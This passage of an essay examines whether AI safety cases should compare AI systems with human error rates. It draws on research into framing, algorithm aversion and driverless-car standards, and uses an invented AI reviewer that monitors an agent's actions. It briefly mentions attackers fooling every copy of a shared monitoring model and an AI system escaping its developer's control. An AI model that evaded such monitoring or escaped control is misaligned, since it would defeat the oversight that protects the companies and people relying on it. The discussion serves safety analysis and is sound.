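That could still weaken oversight. A team that wants an AI reviewer approved has a strong reason to pay for an audit if the board requires one, but loses that reason if the employees' 40 failures are enough to persuade the board. In both studies, the human figures raised recommendations by more than the promise of six months' work did, so a company that cares only about approval might find it cheaper to publish the comparison than to improve the system. The researchers did not ask whether such a company would then refuse to pay for improvements.

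### A frame or a new fact?

It is tempting to call all this a framing effect, but the two groups did not have the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment shows the difference. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

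- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

Of the 152 students in this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students chose between the following:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Programme D has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A. Tversky and Kahneman saw similar reversals among university teachers and doctors.

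Diminishing sensitivity can explain the reversal without any help from loss aversion. With the exponent of 0.88 from their later formula, saving 600 people is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200. A one-in-three chance of saving them is therefore worth about 0.88 times as much as saving 200 for certain, so the certain option is better. For deaths the same curve favours the gamble. Losing 600 people feels about 1.43 times as bad as losing 400, and a two-in-three chance of it about 0.95 times as bad. (This leaves out the decision weights.)

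A *pure frame* changes only how the options are described, as in the disease problem. But participants who saw the human figures learned something new about one of their two options.

So the 0.65 SD effect is not purely a measure of bias. Some of it may come from a change of reference point, but some, perhaps most, is a sensible response to evidence. If the effect comes from information, not publishing a human baseline deprives managers of something they need. But if it comes from emphasis, two honest presentations of the same numbers could lead to different decisions, which gives whoever prepares them considerable influence.

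### Judging options alone or side by side

A number can mean little to people until they have something to compare it with. Research on *joint evaluation*, where people see the options side by side, and *separate evaluation*, where each person sees only one, helps explain why.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a special computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only ten programs but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. They knew what a good grade was but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Hsee argues that an attribute has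 less influence when people find it hard to evaluate on its own, and that a second option makes it easier to evaluate.

A figure such as 71% men is probably hard to evaluate in this sense. Participants who did not see the recruiters' figure knew that the software's results were unequal, but they didn't know whether this was unusually bad for technical hiring. They may have relied on the simpler fact that the algorithm was biased.

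Seeing two options side by side also gives people information, and another of Hsee's experiments tested whether information alone could change their judgments. Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for CD players. One player had better sound, with distortion of 0.003%, but held only five discs. The other had distortion of 0.01% and held 20. Students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound, while students who saw only one offered more if it was the one that held more discs. Hsee then told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% in the best players to 0.012% in the worst. With that information, even students who saw only one player offered more if it was the one with better sound.

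*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports another experiment directly relevant to the promised fairness work. In it, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. The applicant's score and the information about the exam varied between groups.

| What the students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
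|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew only the average mainly distinguished between scores above and below it. For them, improving from 1,300 to 1,400 raised the rating by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. For students who knew the range, the same improvement raised it by 1.8 points. A ceiling cannot explain the smaller increase, because 6.8 is well below the maximum rating of 10.

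The human figures in the hiring case may work like the average exam score. A manager can see from them that the algorithm does better than humans, but not how much better it could be. If so, showing the best achievable result as well should restore some of the value managers place on further improvement. The best result is fairly obvious in lending, since a fair bank would charge equally reliable borrowers the same, but less obvious in hiring, where the right share of women depends on who applies and how qualified they are. Comparing the two cases would therefore be informative, but the main analysis combines them.

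To separate framing from information, researchers could give managers the invented figures for the AI reviewer and assign them randomly to three groups.

| Group | Figures the managers see (harmful actions per 1,000) | Comparison the text emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| AI figures only | AI review 10, with audit 5 | None |
| All figures, human comparison | Employees 40, AI review 10, with audit 5, perfect review 0 | The employees' 40 |
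| All figures, zero comparison | Employees 40, AI review 10, with audit 5, perfect review 0 | Zero failures |

All the managers would then say how much they would pay each year for the audit, assuming that the company had already adopted the AI reviewer. This assumption separates the value of the audit from the decision to adopt the reviewer. The amount would have no upper limit, so a ceiling could not hide differences in the answers. Managers would also see figures for exactly what the audit achieves, so they could not disagree about whether it works.

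The two groups that see all the figures have the same information, so if managers who read the zero comparison offer more for the audit, as prospect theory predicts, the emphasis must be responsible. If both groups offer the same amount, but less than managers who see only the AI figures, the extra information made the audit seem less valuable. Both effects could also occur together. The experiment would be more useful with two more groups who learn that the employees let through only five harmful actions, so that AI review without the audit is worse than the process it replaced.

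Even a clear result would apply most directly to failures that happen often enough to measure. Cowgill and colleagues studied unequal treatment, which companies can measure from their own records and which participants associated with lawsuits and bad publicity. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, and there may be no human failure rate to compare it with.

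## Other experiments comparing AI with people

Cowgill and colleagues gave managers a new fact as well as a comparison when they showed them how unequal the human process was. A survey in eight European countries came closer to isolating the comparison because it changed only the order of two questions. Florian Stoeckel, Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovacs asked about 11,000 people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in hiring for public-sector jobs, once for a selection process run by AI and once for one run by human recruiters. A random half rated AI first, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*.

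Respondents who had already thought about human recruiters worried less about AI than those who rated AI first. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people worried more about human recruiters if they had already thought about AI. Both shifts favour AI. A general tendency to express more concern, or less, on the second question can't explain them, because concern fell for AI and rose for recruiters. The university's announcements do not give the size of either shift, and a survey of 11,000 people can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

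The questions included no figures on how any AI system or recruiter had performed, so the result suggests that a comparison can make AI look better without new evidence about AI. However, some respondents may have read the second question as "compared with what you just rated" and changed their rating without changing their minds about the risk.

In the University of Exeter announcement, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on the failings of human decision-makers instead of showing that a specific system is fair. This warning applies less to measured comparisons. If managers learn that a company's recruiters produce a larger gap than its software does, they have evidence about that software, which voters do not get from a reminder that recruiters can be prejudiced.

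### Algorithm aversion

Many people distrust algorithms even when they have good evidence in the algorithm's favour. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, define *algorithm aversion* as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms that generally perform better. They also describe a weaker form, in which people prefer humans when there is no clear evidence about which performs better.

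Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) introduced the term "algorithm aversion". In five experiments, participants predicted real outcomes, such as the success of MBA students, and chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a human forecaster. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes became much less likely to choose it, even if it had outperformed the human.

But people sometimes prefer AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*, which covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and did not think the task required attention to individual circumstances. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer humans. For example, patients often want a human doctor even when an AI system is better at identifying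 skin cancer, because they feel that a doctor will take account of their particular situation.

A human baseline addresses only the first condition. It can persuade people that AI makes fewer mistakes, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a person to consider their case. This limitation would matter little for the AI reviewer in the invented example, since few people feel a command to delete a file deserves individual attention, but it could matter a lot in hiring or medicine.

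The meta-analysis also found that people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Surveys may therefore overstate how readily people will use AI.

### When AI is the established choice

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, participants probably see the human as the usual choice and the algorithm as the new one, so some of the aversion could be a preference for whatever is already in place. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) separated this preference from aversion to algorithms themselves by telling some participants that the algorithm was the conventional choice.

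In the first of their two studies, 594 people in the United States read about a college that screened its applicants either with human admissions officers or with an algorithm. The college had relied on this conventional method for ten years, and 85% of the industry used the same one. Participants then read about a test in which either an officer or the algorithm tried to pick out, from 100 old applications, the 30 from students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16. Each participant saw a result for only one method, either the conventional one or the alternative. In the second study, 605 people read a similar story about a company that makes loudspeakers, in which the inspector missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

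The table shows how many participants still recommended the method that had made the mistakes.

| Conventional method | Method that made the mistakes | Admissions study | Loudspeaker study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When humans were the convention, participants were far more likely to recommend a failed human than a failed algorithm. When the algorithm was the convention, this gap disappeared in the admissions study and reversed in the loudspeaker study. Tariq and colleagues conclude that being the convention can completely offset algorithm aversion in people's choices.

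That conclusion needs a qualification, because with the algorithm as the convention, the comparison is between an established algorithm and a human newcomer. An established human who failed kept the support of 55% and 48% of participants, while an established algorithm that failed kept only 19% and 31%. People still seem to have treated the algorithm more harshly than a human in the same role, but being established helped it enough to make up for this.

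Conventional status had less effect on how serious the mistakes seemed. Participants rated the seriousness of the mistakes and their own concern from 1 to 6, and Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. When humans were the convention, participants rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points higher than identical human mistakes in the admissions study and 0.69 higher in the loudspeaker study. When the algorithm was the convention, they still rated its mistakes higher, but only by 0.31 and 0.23 points, respectively.

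Favouring an established method can be reasonable, because a method that most of an industry has used for ten years probably works tolerably well, and replacing something a college depends on is expensive. Participants therefore had some evidence for the conventional method, as Tariq and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not measure a pure framing effect.

The results suggest that managers in the invented example will find it easier to keep the AI reviewer once it is the normal way to check the agent's actions. Its ten harmful actions per 1,000 may still worry them, but bringing back human review would then be the unfamiliar option, and a few mistakes in a trial could lead them to reject it. This preference for the familiar option is helpful as long as the AI reviewer remains better than people, but it could delay the reviewer's replacement if its performance gets worse.

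Being established gives an algorithm only limited protection from replacement, however. After reading about the mistakes, 81% of participants in the admissions study and 69% in the loudspeaker study recommended replacing the established algorithm with humans. The failure rates were very high, and participants could choose only between the human and the algorithm. Some might have preferred to keep the algorithm and have someone check its work.

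### Losses and near-perfect answers

One might expect loss aversion to make people favor an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, because they should try harder to avoid mistakes they see as losses. Two research teams tested this with money and got opposite results.

*Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (Bockstedt and Buckman, 2025) reports experiments in which participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had outperformed the human on the task. When poor performance cost them money they already had, they chose the two about equally often. The result held for simpler and more complex tasks and for different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the difference to people being more aware of the situation when they could lose something.

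In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024), Bizer, Filiz and colleagues also expected the threat of a loss to make people more willing to use an algorithm. In their experiment, 200 students at a German university earned money in a tedious coding task, then chose between a human investment expert and an algorithm.

| Version | Money already earned | What could happen | Chance with the algorithm | Chance with the expert | Students who chose the expert |
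|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of loss | €5 | Lose €3 | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Chance of gain | €2 | Gain €3 | 70% | 60% | 9% |

In both versions, students finished with €5 or €2, and their chance of the larger sum was 70% with the algorithm and 60% with the expert. Yet more students chose the expert when they could lose money, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Bizer and colleagues suggest that a possible loss makes a decision feel more serious, and that people trust algorithms less when more is at stake.

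The results may conflict partly because the participants started with different preferences. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human when they could gain money, so their aversion to the algorithm had plenty of room to fall. Only 9% of the German students preferred the human in that situation, perhaps because they knew the exact odds. Both experiments changed how participants saw their own money but kept the same choice between a human and an algorithm. They therefore don't test the effect of a human baseline, but they give reason to doubt that describing mistakes as losses will reliably make people favour the safer system.

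Dietvorst (2016) studied what people expect from an algorithm before they will use it, and proposed in *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* that people use their existing forecasting method by default and consider separately whether to adopt an alternative. In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, participants who had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. They did not hold their own forecasts to the same goal. A manager who rejects the AI reviewer for its ten failures but overlooks the employees' 40 makes the same mistake.

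*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants and finds that each further unit of forecasting error bothered people less. This can lead people to prefer the less accurate forecaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm's temperature forecast is always wrong by three degrees, while a human's is exactly right half the time and wrong by eight degrees the other half, an average error of four degrees. If the badness people feel equals the square root of the error, it averages √3, or about 1.7, for the algorithm and (0 + √8) / 2, or about 1.4, for the human, so the human seems better despite being less accurate on average.

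Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between methods according to how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. They also preferred methods whose performance varied more, other things being equal. Participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm in unpredictable areas, where it seldom gets close to perfection. This pattern is diminishing sensitivity measured from a perfect answer, much like the zero-failure standard. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, describes it as prioritising being right over minimising average error.

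If people applied this preference to safety, they would tolerate a system that usually works perfectly but occasionally fails very badly. The preference would be a poor basis for choosing a reviewer for a powerful AI agent. It is unclear whether people would apply it to safety, because a large forecasting error may feel different from a large accident.

The findings on investment also conflict. Dietvorst and Bharti suggest that people may refuse even the best algorithm for investing, because markets are so uncertain. But MIT Sloan cites forecasting stock trends as a task for which people readily choose AI, and 84% of the students tested by Bizer and colleagues chose the algorithm. Those students chose between two stated chances of success, so they had no special reason to hope for a near-perfect answer from the expert.

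### Mistakes that people would not make

Comparisons with a human baseline usually use averages, but people also draw conclusions from particular mistakes. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans. They gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no worse on the problems that people found harder. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on those problems. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

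This can lead people to use AI too much as well as too little. In another experiment, humans solved 78% of one set of problems and the AI solved 66%. On a harder set, humans solved only 23% and the AI again solved 66%. The best choice was to use humans for the first set and AI for the second. After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants chose AI for everything when it had a name and a human style of conversation, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The experiment had only 117 participants, but it illustrates a danger in judging AI by its average performance. An AI reviewer could let through fewer harmful actions overall than the employees and still miss a type of attack that they would notice.

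Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a reasonable person might have made. Of the parents who saw these, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger mistakes. The public may therefore trust one system more than another with the same failure rate.

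### Which driver is the baseline?

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because most people have an opinion about human driving. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving vehicles, and others judged vehicles with human drivers. By comparing the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted, the researchers estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

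One reason for such demands may be the *better-than-average effect*, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Svenson (1981) asked students in the United States and Sweden how safely they drove compared with the others in their group. In the American group, 88% placed themselves in the safer half, as did 77% of the Swedish group.

*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found the same effect in an online survey of US drivers. Most said self-driving cars would have to be safer than they believed their own driving to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. A car that is safer than the average driver could still be well below that standard.

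Whether a driverless car seems like a gain or a loss can depend on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose the average driver has ten crashes over some very long distance and a driverless car has seven. Compared with the average driver, the car has three fewer crashes, a gain worth +2.6 on Tversky and Kahneman's value function. Someone who expects to have only five crashes, and compares the car with their own driving, sees two more crashes, a loss worth −4.1.

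Some drivers who think they are safer than average are right. A small number of very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate so much that most drivers are below it. Someone who never drives drunk or tired has good reason to expect fewer crashes than average. But 88% of a group cannot be in its safer half, so many drivers must be overconfident.

The right baseline also depends on the decision. People deciding whether to let a self-driving car take them to work should compare it with their own driving, judged as accurately as they can. Their own driving is much less relevant when they decide whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, because the cars would mostly replace other drivers. Nees's respondents still wanted the cars to be safer than themselves in that case too.

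In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) report three experiments with 4,566 people on the better-than-average effect and algorithm aversion. They conclude that both biases make consumers unwilling to adopt driverless cars unless the cars are extremely safe, and that the biases are hard to overcome. They suggest that advocates may have emphasized safety too much. That may be good marketing advice, but regulators still have to decide how safe the cars must be.

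All three studies predate the spread of robotaxis, and public demands may have changed since. A robotaxi passenger would otherwise be driven by someone else, so overconfidence in one's own driving should matter less than it does for someone buying a self-driving car. If robotaxis become the conventional way to travel in a city, the results of Tariq and colleagues suggest that residents will be slower to abandon them after a crash, though they may still judge the crash more harshly than one caused by a person.

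### Approval of AI and support for safeguards

Across these studies, people's judgements of AI change with the order of the questions, the method already in use and the driver they have in mind, so their attitude to AI is probably not fixed. The direction of the change is harder to predict. Thinking about human bias made AI look better, for example, but drivers who compare a self-driving car with themselves may want more from it than from the average driver. The experiments on losses even gave conflicting results on whether the same kind of framing helps or hurts AI.

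Most of this research measures whether people approve of AI or would use it. Few studies measure how much checking people would want afterwards, and approval is a poor proxy for that. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human did very little checking. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

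An organisation could therefore gain much of the approval that human oversight brings without providing much oversight. Chen and colleagues' participants judged decisions about others, and people affected by the decisions might be more demanding. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that people subject to a decision react differently from observers.

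## Whether a safety case should use the human baseline

In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, managers became readier to adopt an algorithm once they saw how people did the same job. Whether that is a good reason to adopt one is a separate question. The argument for judging AI against the human baseline has four premises:

- Some process will do the job, with or without AI.
- Rejecting the AI leaves the harms of the existing process in place.
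- Evaluators can measure the harms of both processes.
- Decision-makers should choose the process that does less harm.

If all of this is true, the AI reviewer in the invented example should replace the employees, because it lets through ten harmful actions per 1,000 and they let through 40. It doesn't matter that both let some through. But each premise can be false, and some are most likely to be false for the most powerful AI systems.

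### Comparing real alternatives

The general case comes from economics. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticised what he called the "nirvana approach" to public policy, which compares an existing institution with an ideal one, and preferred to compare institutions that could actually exist. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-commercial body should therefore pay for research. Demsetz replied that examining only private companies cannot show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens the mistake to a skating judge giving the prize to the second contestant after watching only the first.

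Demsetz also described a "free lunch" fallacy, which is calling an arrangement inefficient because it leaves some risk, without counting the cost of removing it. Some iron ore stays in the ground because digging it out is too expensive, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

A board that rejects the AI reviewer without asking about the employees makes the skating judge's mistake of choosing after examining only one option. An enthusiast who points to the employees' 40 failures and assumes that AI must be better makes the same mistake. The enthusiast's reasoning resembles the reasoning Demsetz criticised in Arrow, who found fault with the existing institution and recommended a new one. Demsetz's argument supports comparing the AI reviewer with the employees, but it gives no reason to presume that the AI is better.

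In a passage quoted in Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), Demsetz allows an ideal to serve as a yardstick for all the practical alternatives. A board may therefore measure the AI reviewer against zero failures if it measures the employees the same way.

RAND, an American research organisation, has applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. Its *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that waiting for perfect cars means "keeping far-from-perfect human drivers behind the wheel". In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) then estimated how waiting would affect road deaths in the United States. They modelled 500 possible futures, varying assumptions such as how fast the cars spread and improved.

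RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators require near-perfection, so the cars arrive only in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run in any of the futures.

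This result depends on the cars learning mainly from being on the road. If developers could improve them just as quickly without widespread use, waiting might cause few or no additional deaths, but Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. The result also depends on developers continuing to improve the cars after release. If beating the average driver removed the pressure to do so, and the cars stayed only 10% safer, most of the benefit would disappear.

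Kalra did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver. A backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, she warned, so the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.)

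### Precedents in transport

Transport regulators have long compared new systems with existing ones, but they add conditions. French law requires a new metro or tram system to be *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), meaning at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones. European railway standards describe the same principle. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) applies it to some local passenger lines, using the EU's rules for assessing railway risks.

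The French agency that oversees the safety of these systems, STRMTG, explains the limits of the comparison in its guidance. According to STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022):

- The older system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Matching an unsafe system is not enough.
- The new system must take account of improvements in technical standards since the older one was built.
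- Fewer accidents to individuals, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot make up for a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments.
- The operator gets no credit for passengers who would otherwise have travelled by road.

Without the last condition, a new tram could pass because it was safer than a car, even if it was much more dangerous than existing trams. STRMTG fears that this would lower the safety of future systems.

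France has extended the principle to driverless shuttles and lorries. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent Systèmes de transports routier automatisés* (2025), an operator that relies on a comparison must generally compare its system with another automated one, or analyse the risks in detail if no suitable system exists. It therefore cannot use the comparison to argue that its shuttle is safe enough because it is safer than human drivers.

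The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses human drivers as a baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to ensure that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

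The UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes setting the standard at careful and competent driving and no higher. It calls an expectation of zero collisions unrealistic. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the benefits. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

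Germany's ethics commission on automated driving treated the human baseline as a minimum in its 2017 guidelines. The commission considered automated driving justifiable only if it promised at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, a condition the guidelines called a "positive balance of risks". The commission also put the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, and its long-term aim was to keep reducing harm until there was none.

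### When AI adds to the work

The argument for the human baseline assumes that AI takes over a fixed amount of work. But AI is often cheap, so organisations may use it to do more. An AI that makes half as many errors per action but takes ten times as many actions causes five times as much harm. The change in total harm is

(new error rate × new number of actions) − (old error rate × old number of actions).

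Suppose the employees in the invented company review 1,000 risky actions a month. The AI reviewer's error rate is a quarter of theirs, so total harm falls only if the agent takes fewer than four times as many risky actions as before. The agent could easily take more, because the employees' slow reviews may have limited how many it took. If it took 10,000 a month, the AI reviewer would let through 100 harmful actions, compared with the 40 that the employees let through when reviewing 1,000.

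The extra actions presumably bring benefits, and the company may reasonably accept some extra harm for them. But it can no longer argue that the harm would have happened anyway. It has to show that the extra work is worth the extra harm, which it can't do by comparing error rates.

Driverless cars could be as careful as the best human drivers and still cause more crashes in total if cheap rides led people to travel much more or to give up trains. The UK's requirement that road safety improve overall addresses this problem, at least in principle, but the government overlooks it when it concludes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will make the roads safer.

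### When many copies fail together

Average error rates also don't show whether failures happen together. If 100 companies each have a human reviewer with an independent 1% chance of failing badly in any given year, one reviewer fails per year on average. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million, and the chance that all 100 do is 10<sup>-200</sup>.

Now suppose all 100 companies switch to one AI model, which has a 0.5% chance of failing each year and fails everywhere if it fails. The average number of failures falls to 0.5 a year, so the model easily beats the human baseline. But there is now a 0.5% chance each year that all the companies fail at once.

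Whether this is worse depends on how much harm simultaneous failures do. If 100 simultaneous failures do 100 times as much harm as one, the AI halves the average harm. If they do more than 200 times as much, the AI is worse, because a 0.5% chance of 200 times the harm of one failure equals the harm of one failure, which is what the human reviewers cause on average. Simultaneous failures could be that bad if, for instance, companies normally rely on each other's services to recover.

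The example exaggerates the difference. Human reviewers often have similar training and fall for the same tricks, so their failures are not independent. Copies of a model that check different actions also won't all fail on the same day. But an attacker who finds a way to fool one copy can use it against the others, and an AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the mistakes the agent tends to make.

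The French treatment of collective accidents suggests giving simultaneous failures their own acceptance criterion instead of averaging them with the rest. A company could also use several different models, or keep some human reviewers, even if this slightly raised its average error rate.

### Risks with no human counterpart

For some harms, there is no existing process to compare the AI with. If a publicly available language model helps someone make a biological weapon, or an AI system escapes its developer's control, there is no group of workers whose failure rate could serve as the baseline. Rejecting the AI in these cases avoids a new harm rather than leaving an old one in place.

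The usual term for what a system adds is *marginal risk*, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline. The AI reviewer's marginal risk relative to the employees is 10 − 40 = −30 harmful actions per 1,000. For a danger that would not exist without the AI, the marginal risk is the whole risk. (Some developers use competing AI models as the baseline instead, which makes the marginal risk look smaller.)

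Part of a new risk may still have a human counterpart. Employees can steal secrets or take bribes, so a company could compare the chance that an AI agent leaks its data with the chance that an employee does. But this comparison doesn't cover things an agent might do that no employee could, such as running thousands of copies of itself. For those, a safety case needs a limit that doesn't depend on human performance.

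### How well anyone has measured people

Even where a human process exists, its failure rate may be uncertain. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers often claim "super-human" performance.

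Sample size is a common difficulty. Suppose the employees' rate of 40 per 1,000 comes from 20 failures in a sample of 500 actions. The standard error is about nine per 1,000, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 58 per 1,000. An AI reviewer that lets through ten harmful actions per 1,000 would be better than the employees anywhere in that range, but one that lets through 30 might not be.

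A human baseline can be biased in favour of either the humans or the AI. Companies usually know only about the failures that somebody noticed, which makes their employees look safer than they are. But if evaluators recruit people without the relevant experience and give them little time, the AI will look better than it should.

Regulators of driverless cars avoid part of the problem by judging behaviour instead of crash rates. The draft British principles cover behaviour such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. According to the UK government, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Examiners can test such behaviour before a car goes on sale, but a car could pass and still crash in a situation that no human driver would find difficult.

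Sometimes evaluators don't know the right answers for either process. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare them anyway. They give four reasons why answers may be missing:

- Nobody can know them. For example, a court cannot observe what a defendant held in jail would have done if released on bail.
- They arrive too late, as when a supplier turns out to be fraudulent years after winning a contract.
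- They cost too much to establish.
- An organisation doesn't want to collect or publish them.

The MARIA framework replaces accuracy with things that evaluators can observe. These include how consistent each system's answers are when someone repeats or rewords a question, how well it does on standard tests, and how it does against the other system in games, such as trying to change the opponent's mind. One system counts as better only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the two count as incomparable.

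Chen, Ma and colleagues tried part of this on an organisation in which two people score each application and a third decides if the scores differ too much. The proposal was to replace one of the first two scorers with AI. The AI's scores were stable, but it agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. There were also signs that its scoring might favour large vendors.

None of this shows whether the AI made better decisions. A reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent, and an AI that notices a fraud both people missed will disagree with them. Chen, Ma and colleagues also assume that the human process carries tolerable risk and that the AI adds no new kind of risk that would overwhelm existing safeguards. A safety case ought to establish both of these. MARIA is probably more useful for finding cases where people and AI disagree, so that experts can spend their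 limited time on the important ones.

### Does the status quo deserve its standing?

Using the human baseline as the pass mark treats the present amount of harm as acceptable. Chen, Ma and colleagues note that organisations rarely measure the risks of their existing processes and usually accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong, or because there was no better alternative.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a way to check for *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are, in *The Reversal Test* (2006). People who think that changing something in one direction would be bad should consider whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they think so, they should explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. In Bostrom and Ord's main example, people who object to raising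 human intelligence rarely want to lower it.

In the invented company, the relevant quantity is spending on review. Suppose management would refuse to save money by letting 60 harmful actions through, but would also refuse to hire enough people to reduce the number to 20. It should then be able to explain why 40 is the right balance. It may have compared the costs, but more likely 40 is just what the present team lets through. That is a poor reason to accept 40 from an AI reviewer that could reduce the number to five with an audit.

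A similar thought experiment works against people who reject the AI. If the AI reviewer had been in place for years, few managers would agree to replace it with employees who let through four times as many harmful actions. Managers who would refuse that change but still prefer the employees today need a reason other than familiarity.

A company may have good reason to require more of an AI than of the human reviewers it would replace. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs and the risk of unforeseen effects can justify keeping things as they are. The company has years of experience of how its reviewers fail, but only test results for the AI, and it may find it hard to rehire experienced reviewers if the AI performs poorly. It could therefore reasonably require the AI to beat the reviewers by a wide margin at first, and reduce the margin as evidence from real use accumulates.

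### Who bears the risk and who answers for it

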